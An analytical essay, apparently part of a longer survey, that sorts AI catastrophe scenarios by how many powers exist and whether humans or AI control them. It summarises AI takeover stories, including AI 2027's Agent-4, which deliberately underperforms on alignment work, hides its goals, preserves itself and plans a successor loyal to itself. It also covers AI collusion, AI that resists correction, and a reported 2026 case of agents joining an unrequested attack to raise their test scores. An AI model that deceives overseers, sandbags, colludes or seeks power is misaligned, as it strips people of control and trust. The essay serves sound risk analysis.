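Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tells the best-known story of the AI-led version. Researchers build an AI system that can improve itself. Once it is better than they are at designing AI, it rapidly improves itself further and gains other abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy. It then prepares in secret, behaving well while it gathers resources, and attacks when it is strong enough to win openly.

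The AI system could be pursuing a goal that its developers specified badly, such as maximising production, or one that arose by accident in training. The origin of the goal makes little difference to the takeover, because power would help the system achieve either kind.

Bostrom's story assumes that a single system becomes overwhelmingly capable in a world otherwise much like today's. That looks less likely now that several companies have systems of similar strength and people use them widely. In Kokotajlo's slow-takeoff version, one system also takes over, but it starts as one of many working throughout the economy. These systems are misaligned to different degrees, and each has good reason to obey the authorities. One of them buys more hardware and spends more of its effort on improving itself, which helps it pull further ahead until it can defeat all the others. This takeover seems easier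 to interrupt than Bostrom's, because the system's rivals would have AI of their own and might notice it buying up chips. But they would have to realise in time that it was trying to take power and not just running a successful business.

The most detailed account is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Co-author Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wrote it because people often predicted some sort of AI takeover without working out what it would look like.

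By September 2027 in the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and its honesty could be checked in only a few areas. A single copy does not mind being shut down, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves and gain influence, so it makes sense to count them as one actor. They do most of what they are told because OpenBrain would otherwise notice and retrain them. But they hold back on research that might expose them, and they plan to make their successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company's written rules.

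Agent-5 would thus have a secret loyalty to an AI. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden loyalties, also lists misaligned AI as a possible attacker, alongside states, insiders and terrorists. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds that the attacker could be a combination of outsiders, insiders and AI.

OpenBrain partly catches Agent-4 when an older system finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some alignment tasks. This suggests that the copies were using some of their ability to do the work badly. Other tests suggest that they think about deception and takeover more than their work requires. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

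The scenario then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the American and Chinese AI systems eventually agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, so a single AI power emerges through a bargain instead of a war. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain solves the alignment problem. The team said in an interview on Lawfare that nobody controls the AI systems in the race ending, while a committee of company executives and government officials, including the president, has control in the slowdown ending. The endings therefore fall in the two concentrated cells. Even the slowdown ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote as the more hopeful one, leaves a small group in control of superhuman AI, which is step 2 of the coup model.

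### How the forecast has held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues have graded their own predictions, mostly on speed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By the summer, the group's estimate had risen to 70–90%. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that 75% of the predicted pace would bring fully automated coding in mid-2027. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

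The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their timelines both later and earlier. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median estimates had been somewhat later. Outside forecasters at FutureSearch (2026) had been more cautious from the start, and three of the scenario's forecasters drifted towards their view during 2025. Two of the three moved back in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

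They also admit that one prediction was clearly wrong. They had expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and as far as they know, it has not done so.

None of this shows whether a system like Agent-4 would want power, or whether a company would keep using it after a warning. The nearest real test of the second question came in July 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was more cautious than OpenBrain is in the race ending, but it had to explain an actual attack on another company, which is much harder to ignore than odd test results.

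The scenario also depends on one clear leader. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the real companies are probably closer together. The same project, AI Futures Project, later published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* on its blog. That scenario starts with a four-way race that includes three American companies, which seems a better match for 2026.

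### A coup by an AI that nobody can verify

If nobody, including Reeves, can check what his AI systems are loyal to, then nobody can tell on the morning after his coup whether it was a human takeover, even though it looks like one. The systems might be loyal to him, or to somebody else who tampered with their training, such as a foreign intelligence service. They might also be misaligned and benefit from having a human president who can talk to foreign governments.

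Readers of Davidson's post disagreed about how much an AI's behaviour would reveal about its alignment. One thought that if AI systems seized a country and then handed power to the person who had ordered the takeover, alignment was probably working. Another replied that misaligned systems that had found humans useful for taking over the United States might still find them useful for some time afterwards.

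Reeves's survival through the first week after the coup is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned AI would have discarded him by then. Suppose that before the coup there is a 60% chance that the AI is loyal to Reeves, a 10% chance that it is loyal to someone else and a 30% chance that it is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would discard him at once in half of cases, and he would survive the week in all other cases, his survival lowers the chance of misalignment from 30% to about 18%. If a misaligned AI would always keep him for at least a week, the chance stays at 30%.

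Reeves could learn more by giving an order that a misaligned AI would have reason to refuse, such as to hand over its weapons and help a team of people build its replacement. An AI that refused would show that it was misaligned, but one that agreed might sabotage the work or pass its own goals to the replacement. To detect this, he would need skilled people he trusted, and he has replaced them. He can't easily recruit others, because most people oppose what he has done.

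Even an AI that was really loyal to Reeves could act against his wishes. Banerjee points out that a planted loyalty has to survive the developer's later training, so the plotter generally has to make the AI resist correction. The AI would then also resist correction by the person it is loyal to. If it had learned to keep Reeves in power instead of doing what he asked, it might not let him resign.

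There are at least three ways to classify the case. It is a human takeover if judged by who started it, but it could be a human or an AI takeover if judged by whose goals shape the distant future. The most useful standard seems to be effective control at a given time, which depends on whether Reeves could redirect or replace the AI if he wanted to. By that standard, the same regime could begin as human-led and become AI-led without anyone noticing. When nobody can verify the AI's loyalty, it is more honest to divide the probability between the two cells than to pick one.

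Hadshar would not try very hard to settle who is in control, and treats human and AI power as the ends of a messy spectrum. That is sensible for describing a regime, but less helpful to people living under Reeves, because waiting for him to die could help them only if he is really in charge.

### Institutions, rivals and obedience

Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Courts, elections and professional norms make it hard to find enough people willing to break the law, and many powerful people would lose out if someone else took everything. But this record comes from a time when every plotter needed many accomplices, so it is strong evidence only about coup attempts that depend on human soldiers. These protections should therefore work until a country automates much of its army and administration, and its institutions can still influence how that happens.

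They offer less protection against an AI system acting for itself. A court can remove a general who plans a coup if someone reports the plan. Agent-4 had no human accomplices who might report it, and OpenBrain had put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

Rival AI companies are a better safeguard against a takeover by people than against one by AI. A plotter at one company has to outmatch the other companies' AI as well as the government, and those companies would have strong reasons to help stop the coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore think the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead. If the plotter is an AI system, the rivals' systems may be misaligned too, and might prefer a share of power to defending their owners. A slow or weak intelligence explosion, in which AI's improvements to AI soon run into diminishing returns, would make both kinds of takeover harder, because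 projects that were behind could catch up.

A human plotter also needs an AI that is capable enough to win power, obedient enough to hand it over and willing to break the law. Hadshar suggests that doubts about alignment could deter plotters, since the AI might turn on them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that the company had not asked for, which ought to strengthen those doubts. But people who attempt coups already accept a considerable risk of prison or death. The plotter would also probably ask the AI whether it could be trusted, and a misaligned AI would falsely say that it could.

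In an AI-led takeover, the AI needs to be obedient only until it is ready to act. It also needs goals long-term enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the ability to hide those goals from developers who are looking for them. The July agents seem to have been trying to get better scores on a test, which is far from a plan to take power.

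## Catastrophes in which power is spread over many

When many AI systems share power, people can lose control without any system planning to take it from them. In the best-known scenarios, AI systems do useful work for companies, police forces and governments, and the harm comes from their combined effects. Writers disagree about the cause. Some blame bad measures of success, others competition between firms, and others institutions that no longer need people. Many human-led powers could also cause a catastrophe, through war, accidents or weapons that small groups can use.

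### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure from those they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning improves systems by trial and error, so it improves persuasion much faster than advice.

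In a hypothetical city with 10,000 burglaries a year, victims report 60% of them. The police tell an AI system to halve the 6,000 reports. The system could prevent half of the burglaries or make reporting so tedious that only 30% of victims bother. Either method would leave 3,000 reports, and the second is probably cheaper.

The city could catch this by surveying its residents, and Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while. But as AI makes society more complicated, people can no longer choose and check the measures themselves, so they hand that job to AI too. That AI also needs a measurable goal, and a system rewarded for good survey results has a reason to influence the survey.

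Christiano expects the same to happen to companies and governments. Firms eventually make most of their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors' shares keep gaining value, but their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time. In the end, human values are just one fairly weak influence on the future among others.

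The argument is more convincing for some goals than for others. Builders cannot hide bridge collapses for long, so measures of bridge safety should stay roughly accurate. Measures of trust, security and political judgement are easier to corrupt, and people need all three to notice that something is wrong.

### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of Christiano's story, the catastrophe comes instead from AI systems that seek influence. Training selects for systems that perform well, and these systems will perform well because good performance gets them more work and authority. Their developers therefore cannot easily distinguish them from systems with the intended goal.

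Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes this outcome more likely. But training changes systems in small steps, so a system might settle on roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

At first the AI systems mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. People may deal with the small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one. Society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts a few systems. Others that had behaved well to keep their positions now gain more by seizing what they can.

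AI systems could all start breaking their rules without agreeing to in advance, just as depositors can start a bank run without planning one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how such a cascade could work. Imagine 100 systems, each of which breaks its rules once a certain number of others have. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first violation triggers the second, and eventually all 100 systems break their rules. If the system with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one system would. The two groups are almost identical, so a history of isolated violations is poor evidence that a cascade is impossible.

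Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people could not simply take the work back. Once the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees did most of the work, they would be much more powerful than humans, and almost none of them would want to reverse the change.

### Firms that trade with one another

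In Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competition does most of the damage. His main scenario, the "production web", goes roughly as follows:

1. Several software companies sell AI assistants that can manage staff. Firms that don't use them fall behind.
2. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they trade mainly with one another. Together, firms in mining, construction, property, energy and robotics can produce everything they need.
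3. Software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Courts see no harm, since consumers are getting cheap goods.
5. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the firms and cannot stop them.
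6. The firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch calls the competition behind this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning it leads to the same result no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may take the lead and some may wander off, but they soon catch up and the group still arrives. He retells the story of the catastrophe with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep their customers, and it ends the same way each time.

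If Critch is right, fixing or closing one firm achieves little, because another takes its place. He thinks people need to weaken the pressure to compete as well as make each AI system safer. He wrote all three versions himself, so their shared ending illustrates his idea but is not evidence for it.

It is also unclear why firms would destroy the water that their own shareholders drink. Critch answers that the firms' real goals come from training for business success, and that nobody fully understands those goals. The story therefore relies on misaligned AI as well as on competition. Without misalignment, it would resemble ordinary pollution, in which every owner wants clean water but gains little by being the only one to stop polluting. Governments have often limited pollution, but in one of Critch's versions they fail because countries with loose rules attract the firms, and strict countries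 have to relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch also describes a fast version, the "flash economy". On day 1, a company releases free software for building organisations that run themselves and negotiate deals. By day 60 dozens exist, and by day 150 they have agreements with almost every major company. The organisations give away houses and win over the public. At the start of the second year, one of them persuades every nuclear power to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders. Then three of the organisations start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

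Each factory takes about six hours to build and leads to five more a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days, far faster than any industry has ever grown. Critch takes no position on how quickly the story could happen. The story is more useful for showing that a catastrophe in this cell doesn't have to end with a single winner. The three organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a war, and humanity dies out even though no AI power has defeated the others.

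### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people more because they have always needed people to function than because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy. The economy needs people as workers and as consumers, whose spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States.

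If AI does the work, wages stop being most people's main source of income, and firms have less reason to make what people want. The change could begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone, because firms and students may stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which makes AI more necessary. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages would not show that workers were safe.

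People might remain rich while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so food and housing might become unaffordable even while entertainment is almost free.

Culture has had a similar safeguard because ideas need people to spread them, so a creed that ruined all of its followers would usually disappear with them. This safeguard no longer applies if AI systems can invent ideas and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it, their writing became training data, and users later found that they could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model with a few lines of text.

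States have depended on people too, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. That reason weakens as AI replaces taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean.

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' attempts to correct one another could make things worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces the lost wages, but people who used to fund the government now depend on it. If the state also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains influence over what voters read. People end up relying on the state for nearly everything at the same time as it stops needing them. Companies, meanwhile, can use their profits to influence both politicians and public opinion,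 as the tobacco industry did for decades.

The paper proposes several remedies, including human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. The more a restriction costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that accept the cost may lose ground to those that don't.

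The scenarios differ in how much they depend on misaligned AI. The last column of the table is a judgement about each scenario's logic.

| Scenario | What replaces the villain | Could it happen if every AI did what its owner wanted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, first part | Measures that stand in for what people care about | Hardly, unless owners asked for the wrong thing |
| Christiano, second part | Influence-seeking systems that training produces by accident | No |
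| Critch | Competition between firms | Yes, if owners could not agree to limit the damage |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that stop needing people | Yes for most people; for everyone, this is disputed |

### Collusion and conflict among AI systems

AI systems that serve different owners might also harm people by working together. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) warns that millions or billions of agents, each doing its job properly, could collude by accident and set off something like a stock market crash in other parts of society. It considers this a greater risk than someone's agent booking the wrong flight, since that person will trust the agent less next time.

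For example, two shops might each let an AI agent set the price of a product that costs them $10. Whenever one agent cuts its price, the other does the same within minutes, so neither gains customers and both learn to stay at $18. Each agent has done what its owner wanted and nobody told them to cooperate, but customers pay more than they would if the shops competed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated far more deliberately, although they all came from one developer.

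Collusion matters for the typology because it weakens a major advantage of having many powers, which is that they can check one another. An AI auditor that is lenient with the systems it inspects, in return for similar treatment, is no longer an independent check.

Conflict between AI powers could be just as dangerous for people, who would be caught between them. Critch imagines a slow world war in which both sides reluctantly keep building autonomous weapons until nobody is left. Peace between AI powers would prevent such a war, but it might not help humanity much. In the flash economy, the three organisations make a deal that protects them from one another, and people have no part in it.

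### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Davidson, who also studied AI-enabled coups, replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that everyone could lose power even if people solved the alignment problem, but he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This estimate leaves out slow disempowerment by misaligned AI. Davidson would also count a slow process that left a few hundred people in charge as power concentration, so much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe falls into that category in his comparison. He calls his notes very rough and says they took a couple of days.

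His economic argument is that people will still own the companies, land and computer chips. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among cheap copies should push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned.

The tax may matter more than Davidson suggests. Suppose AI systems came to control 1% of the world's capital, and all capital earned 20% a year. If people spent a quarter of their income, their wealth would grow by 15% a year. If the AI systems reinvested everything, their wealth would grow by 20% a year, and they would control half of all capital after about 108 years. A 25% tax on the AI systems' income would stop their share from growing, but only if a government were able and willing to collect it.

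In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit similarly argued that people would rely on the state more than they do now, because both taxes and property rights depend on it. Another reply explained this greater reliance by comparing workers, who can go on earning if they lose their savings, with pensioners, who may starve if they lose their pensions.

Kulveit also doubted that owning an income means controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A reader objected that British kings did not lose this power gradually or peacefully. Charles I tried to govern against Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew the same could happen to them. The reader seems right that this history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, but the example still shows that someone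 can keep a title and an income long after losing control of both.

They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expects people with money to choose culture that is good for them, and others to copy those who are doing well. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces it can influence demand. He argued that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money can already affect what a billionaire thinks. Another reader was more optimistic, suggesting that even if groups that favour humanity funded only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

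Davidson's best argument is that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and aligned AI could give their leaders honest warnings about what was coming. He doubts that a few dozen people would compete so hard that they all lost everything. Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much leaders control. He expects government AI to serve the institution, which would leave the institution's leaders approving whatever the AI proposed. AI that served the president personally would avoid this but would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

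Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept their own disempowerment. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over. Others would have to make similar deals to keep up.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and the AI systems are misaligned but don't seek power. People who hand over more to AI get ahead of their neighbours, even though the systems spend over 99% of the resources on worthless goals of their own. People adopt beliefs that excuse this. Countries would like to stop, but one country's AI can't trust another's without inspecting its code and training data, and no country will allow that because the inspector might pass on its secrets. Davidson found the case more convincing than he had expected, though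 he still thought the scenario unlikely.

He also argues that people can wait and respond to a gradual problem as it develops, with help from millions of AI researchers. That seems reasonable for mild harms in a working democracy, but it is less reassuring if the problem weakens the institutions that would have to respond.

### Whether society would resist

Davidson mostly considers whether powerful people would give up control, while the philosopher Jedlička focuses more on how everyone else would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but not the feedback that would slow it down.

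Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. People who lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters demanded limits on AI when they went on strike in 2023. He expects conflict to grow between people whose living depends on AI and people it has displaced.

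He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries have such different institutions. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies. This seems to be his most important objection, since a catastrophe isn't existential if it spares a large part of the world that can recover.

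The machine-breakers are a weaker precedent. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived, and farms and textile mills went on to mechanise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help states predict and suppress unrest, and that countries which hold back might lose influence to those that don't. If so, protest works best before a government automates its police and army, as do other safeguards against a coup.

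Public reactions could also speed up the handover. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and co-authors in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. Adults who grew up with AI companions may see limits on AI as an attack on their friends. Jedlička's critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think it would fail, since he allows for decades of gradual change followed by a sudden revolt.

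### War, accidents and weapons for small groups

Many human-led powers could still bring about a catastrophe even if AI systems always did what their operators decided. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Martin examines catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions. He considers war the biggest threat among them because it is obvious how war could lead to mass destruction. He rates its severity as high and its plausibility as moderate, but he bases these ratings on intuition.

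Martin gives three ways AI could make war more likely or more destructive. Countries may believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything, which makes an early attack more tempting. AI may help them invent weapons worse than nuclear ones. Automated command systems may misread a situation and escalate it. In his example, the United States and China build AI-designed bioweapons and drone swarms during an arms race. China then invades Taiwan, which sets off a "60-Second War" that does more damage than a nuclear war could.

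Critch's "flash war" is closer to an accident. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if attacked. One system falsely reports an attack. In one version the response is automatic, and in another, officers have public orders to retaliate. Everyone dies in both versions. A human in the loop is little protection if that person has only the false report and an order to act on it. Better sensors would make the mistake less likely, but a single false report could still start a war.

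Weapons that small groups can use are a separate danger, because deterrence may not work on people who have no territory or don't mind dying. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts. In the near term, Martin is most worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, because AI can do much of the work in software, the damage can be very large, and the methods spread easily. He expects autonomous drones and automated command systems to become a threat later, and nanotechnology and weapons in orbit later still.

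In one of Martin's scenarios, government-backed hackers release an adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system. It spreads through the AI models that banks, hospitals and armies have built into their systems. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services before experts slowly rebuild the systems. Martin thinks such breakdowns are quite plausible but, except for the spread of dangerous weapons, usually lack a clear path to existential catastrophe.

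In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell and colleagues see no immediate existential risk in today's world of many human-led powers. The strict definition of an existential catastrophe supports this view, because even terrible disasters usually allow recovery. Europe, for example, recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. Grey and Segerie report an argument that a permanent collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely. A nuclear war could start this year, but by the same reasoning it would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

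However, a risk that is small in any one year can become large if the situation lasts. Suppose 1,000 groups could make a weapon that would end civilisation, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it each year. The risk would be about 1% a year but about 63% over a century. If AI raised the number of such groups to 10,000, the risk would reach 63% in ten years. These numbers are invented, and defences such as vaccines would presumably improve too. But the example shows how O'Connell and colleagues could be right about the present even if the world can't stay as it is for long.

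Attempts to reduce this risk could also move the world into another cell. Martin warns that governments may need more surveillance to stop people from building such weapons, and may then use it for other purposes and never give it up. The result could be one human-led power that nobody can remove.

### A few owners and many AI-run firms

In one hypothetical case, ten firms produce nearly everything and are draining the water supply. Each firm has a single human owner, but AI systems make all the business decisions. This looks like a world of ten human-led powers if classified by ownership, or ten AI powers if classified by who makes the decisions. Davidson would probably call it power concentration, since almost everybody else has lost their influence.

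A good test of whether people or AI systems are in control is whether the firms obey when all ten owners give the same order. If one owner tells her firm to use less water, it may obey, but a competitor may take the water instead, so she controls her firm but not the outcome. If all ten give that order and the firms obey, people are in control and had only failed to cooperate. If the firms keep using as much water as before, the AI systems are in control.

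Ten people should be able to cooperate if they meet regularly. Suppose each owner earns $10 billion a year if everyone saves water. An owner who cheats earns $18 billion in the first year, after which the agreement collapses and everyone earns $4 billion a year. An owner then gains from cheating only if they value next year's money at less than about 57% of this year's. This supports Davidson's view that a small elite could protect itself. But if one year of cheating made a firm strong enough to buy the other nine, nobody could punish it afterwards, so the agreement would probably fail and leave the world with a single power.

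The owners might also never think to give the order. Like Christiano's investors, they may learn about the water only from reports that their AI systems write. As long as the reports are reassuring, nobody finds out whether the firms would obey it.

Most people would run out of water in all of these cases, but the right response depends on who is in control. If the owners were keeping the profits and ignoring everyone else, a law that gave the owners' shares to the public could help a great deal. It would achieve little if the AI systems ignored their owners. If the owners only needed to reach an agreement, the law might even do harm, because ten people can negotiate more easily than ten million.

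## Typologies that sort by speed, cause or intent

Other writers sort AI catastrophes by how fast they happen, what causes them, or whether anyone intends the harm. Three scenarios make these schemes easier to compare: a coup by generals with obedient AI, Critch's production web of AI-run companies, and a pandemic that terrorists start with a virus they designed using AI. Classifying by the number of powers and who controls them puts each scenario in a different one of the four cells. The coup has one human-led power, the production web has many AI powers, and the pandemic has many human-led powers.

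### Speed and type of misalignment

By 2021, researchers had written so many stories of AI takeover that it was hard to see how they differed. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven of them using three variables, including polarity and speed. Speed means whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, far ahead of the earlier trend.

The remaining variable is the type of misalignment. It is outer if developers trained the system on the wrong objective, and inner if the system picked up some other goal in training, such as avoiding shutdown.

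| Scenario | Speed | AI systems that take over | Misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain in a box (the classic story from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*) | Fast | One | Outer or inner, in two versions |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer |
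| Production web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

AI systems take control in all seven scenarios, so the scenarios fall into only two of the four cells, two in one and five in the other. Sorting by polarity alone groups the flash economy with the production web, although the production web unfolds more slowly and leaves people more time to improve regulation and alignment. It also groups together the two parts of *What failure looks like*, in which the AI systems have quite different goals.

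Clarke and Martin say their three variables are enough to tell the scenarios apart, but three rows of the table are identical, so they also use the degree of misalignment to separate those. They compare the training objective to a window through which an AI system views the world. The window consists of human feedback and statistics such as unemployment. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the window is wide, so faking everything visible through it would be difficult. In Christiano's other story, the window is narrower, and controlling the sensors and reports is easier for AI systems than improving the world. In the production web, almost nothing is visible except output.

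Clarke and Martin predict from this that a narrower window brings an earlier point of no return and a worse ending. They give perhaps even odds that the AI systems leave some humans alone when the window is wide, but consider extinction the only likely outcome of the production web. A narrow window should also lead to more accidents along the way, because training punishes fewer of them. Competition to use AI must therefore be fiercer in the production web, or people would react to the accidents and stop using it.

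The prediction about accidents is the least certain. One of the two noted in the comments that AI systems that plan far ahead from the start would avoid early accidents. For example, a factory's AI and its auditor's AI might both foresee that someone would eventually discover their collusion, and delay colluding until discovery no longer mattered. Small disasters could also damage the institutions that ought to learn from them.

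The distinction between inner and outer misalignment matters mainly for prevention, because a perfect training objective would solve only the outer problem.

The scheme was designed to compare existing stories, and it covers only takeovers by AI. This limits its use here, because it cannot classify the coup or the pandemic.

### Four sources of risk

To cover human wrongdoing as well, one can sort by cause. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe four sources:

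- Malicious use, an intentional cause: people use AI to do harm on a large scale.
- AI race, a structural cause: competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control to it.
- Organizational risks, an accidental cause: a developer with poor safety practices has an accident, as at Chernobyl, or lets its AI leak.
- Rogue AIs, an internal cause: people cannot control an AI system more intelligent than they are.

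The category of organizational risks shows that safety culture matters. The four cells don't show this, because a laboratory accident can happen no matter who holds power.

But Hendrycks and colleagues' category of malicious use combines bioterrorism and the concentration of power, two of the dangers that most need separating. They call these "bottom-up" and "top-down" misuse. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and warn that AI assistants could multiply that number. Restricting access to the most dangerous models, which they suggest, would help against terrorists but could strengthen a would-be dictator. The remedies for the two dangers therefore conflict, and the four-cell classification puts them in different cells.

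The sources also overlap. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, a company in a race spends too little on information security, its AI leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. If that harm is a pandemic, the race, the careless company and the malicious user all helped cause it.

How much overlap between categories matters depends on what the categories are for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used 24 categories designed not to overlap, because experts cannot sensibly rate two risks separately if they are partly the same. Overlap matters less when the categories are used for prevention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that interaction between causes is no reason to merge them, because they can have different safeguards. For example, if a pandemic would require a race, a leak and a terrorist, people could prevent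 it by stopping any one of the three.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by what could reduce them, into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Developers can restrict and monitor a model to prevent misuse, improve their oversight of it to prevent misalignment, and catch most mistakes through ordinary testing.

This works well for three of the groups. Structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and AI systems, are a much larger group, and the paper acknowledges that each often needs its own approach. They include most failures in which several AI systems serve several groups of people, so the entire production web falls in the category with no common remedy. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which is reasonable for a company that controls its own models but not the economy. However,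 readers may mistake structural risks for a minor category because they are the ones left over.

Reducing misalignment can also conflict with reducing misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think this is avoidable in principle, and recommend combining alignment with good governance and with methods that constrain what AI systems can do. Typologies that sort by cause therefore show one of the main conflicts between remedies, but they tend to hide the conflict within misuse between stopping terrorists and stopping dictators.

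### Who is responsible, and who means harm

Computer scientist Stuart Russell and Critch sort by accountability instead. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who create a harmful AI technology. Each "no" ends the series and gives a type:

1. Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
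2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they were willfully indifferent.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, this is criminal weaponization. If they were, it is state weaponization, the sixth type.

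Engineers use similar trees to check that they have not overlooked a way for a machine to fail. Each question has only two answers, so every case falls into some category. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case does not make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but be useless. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

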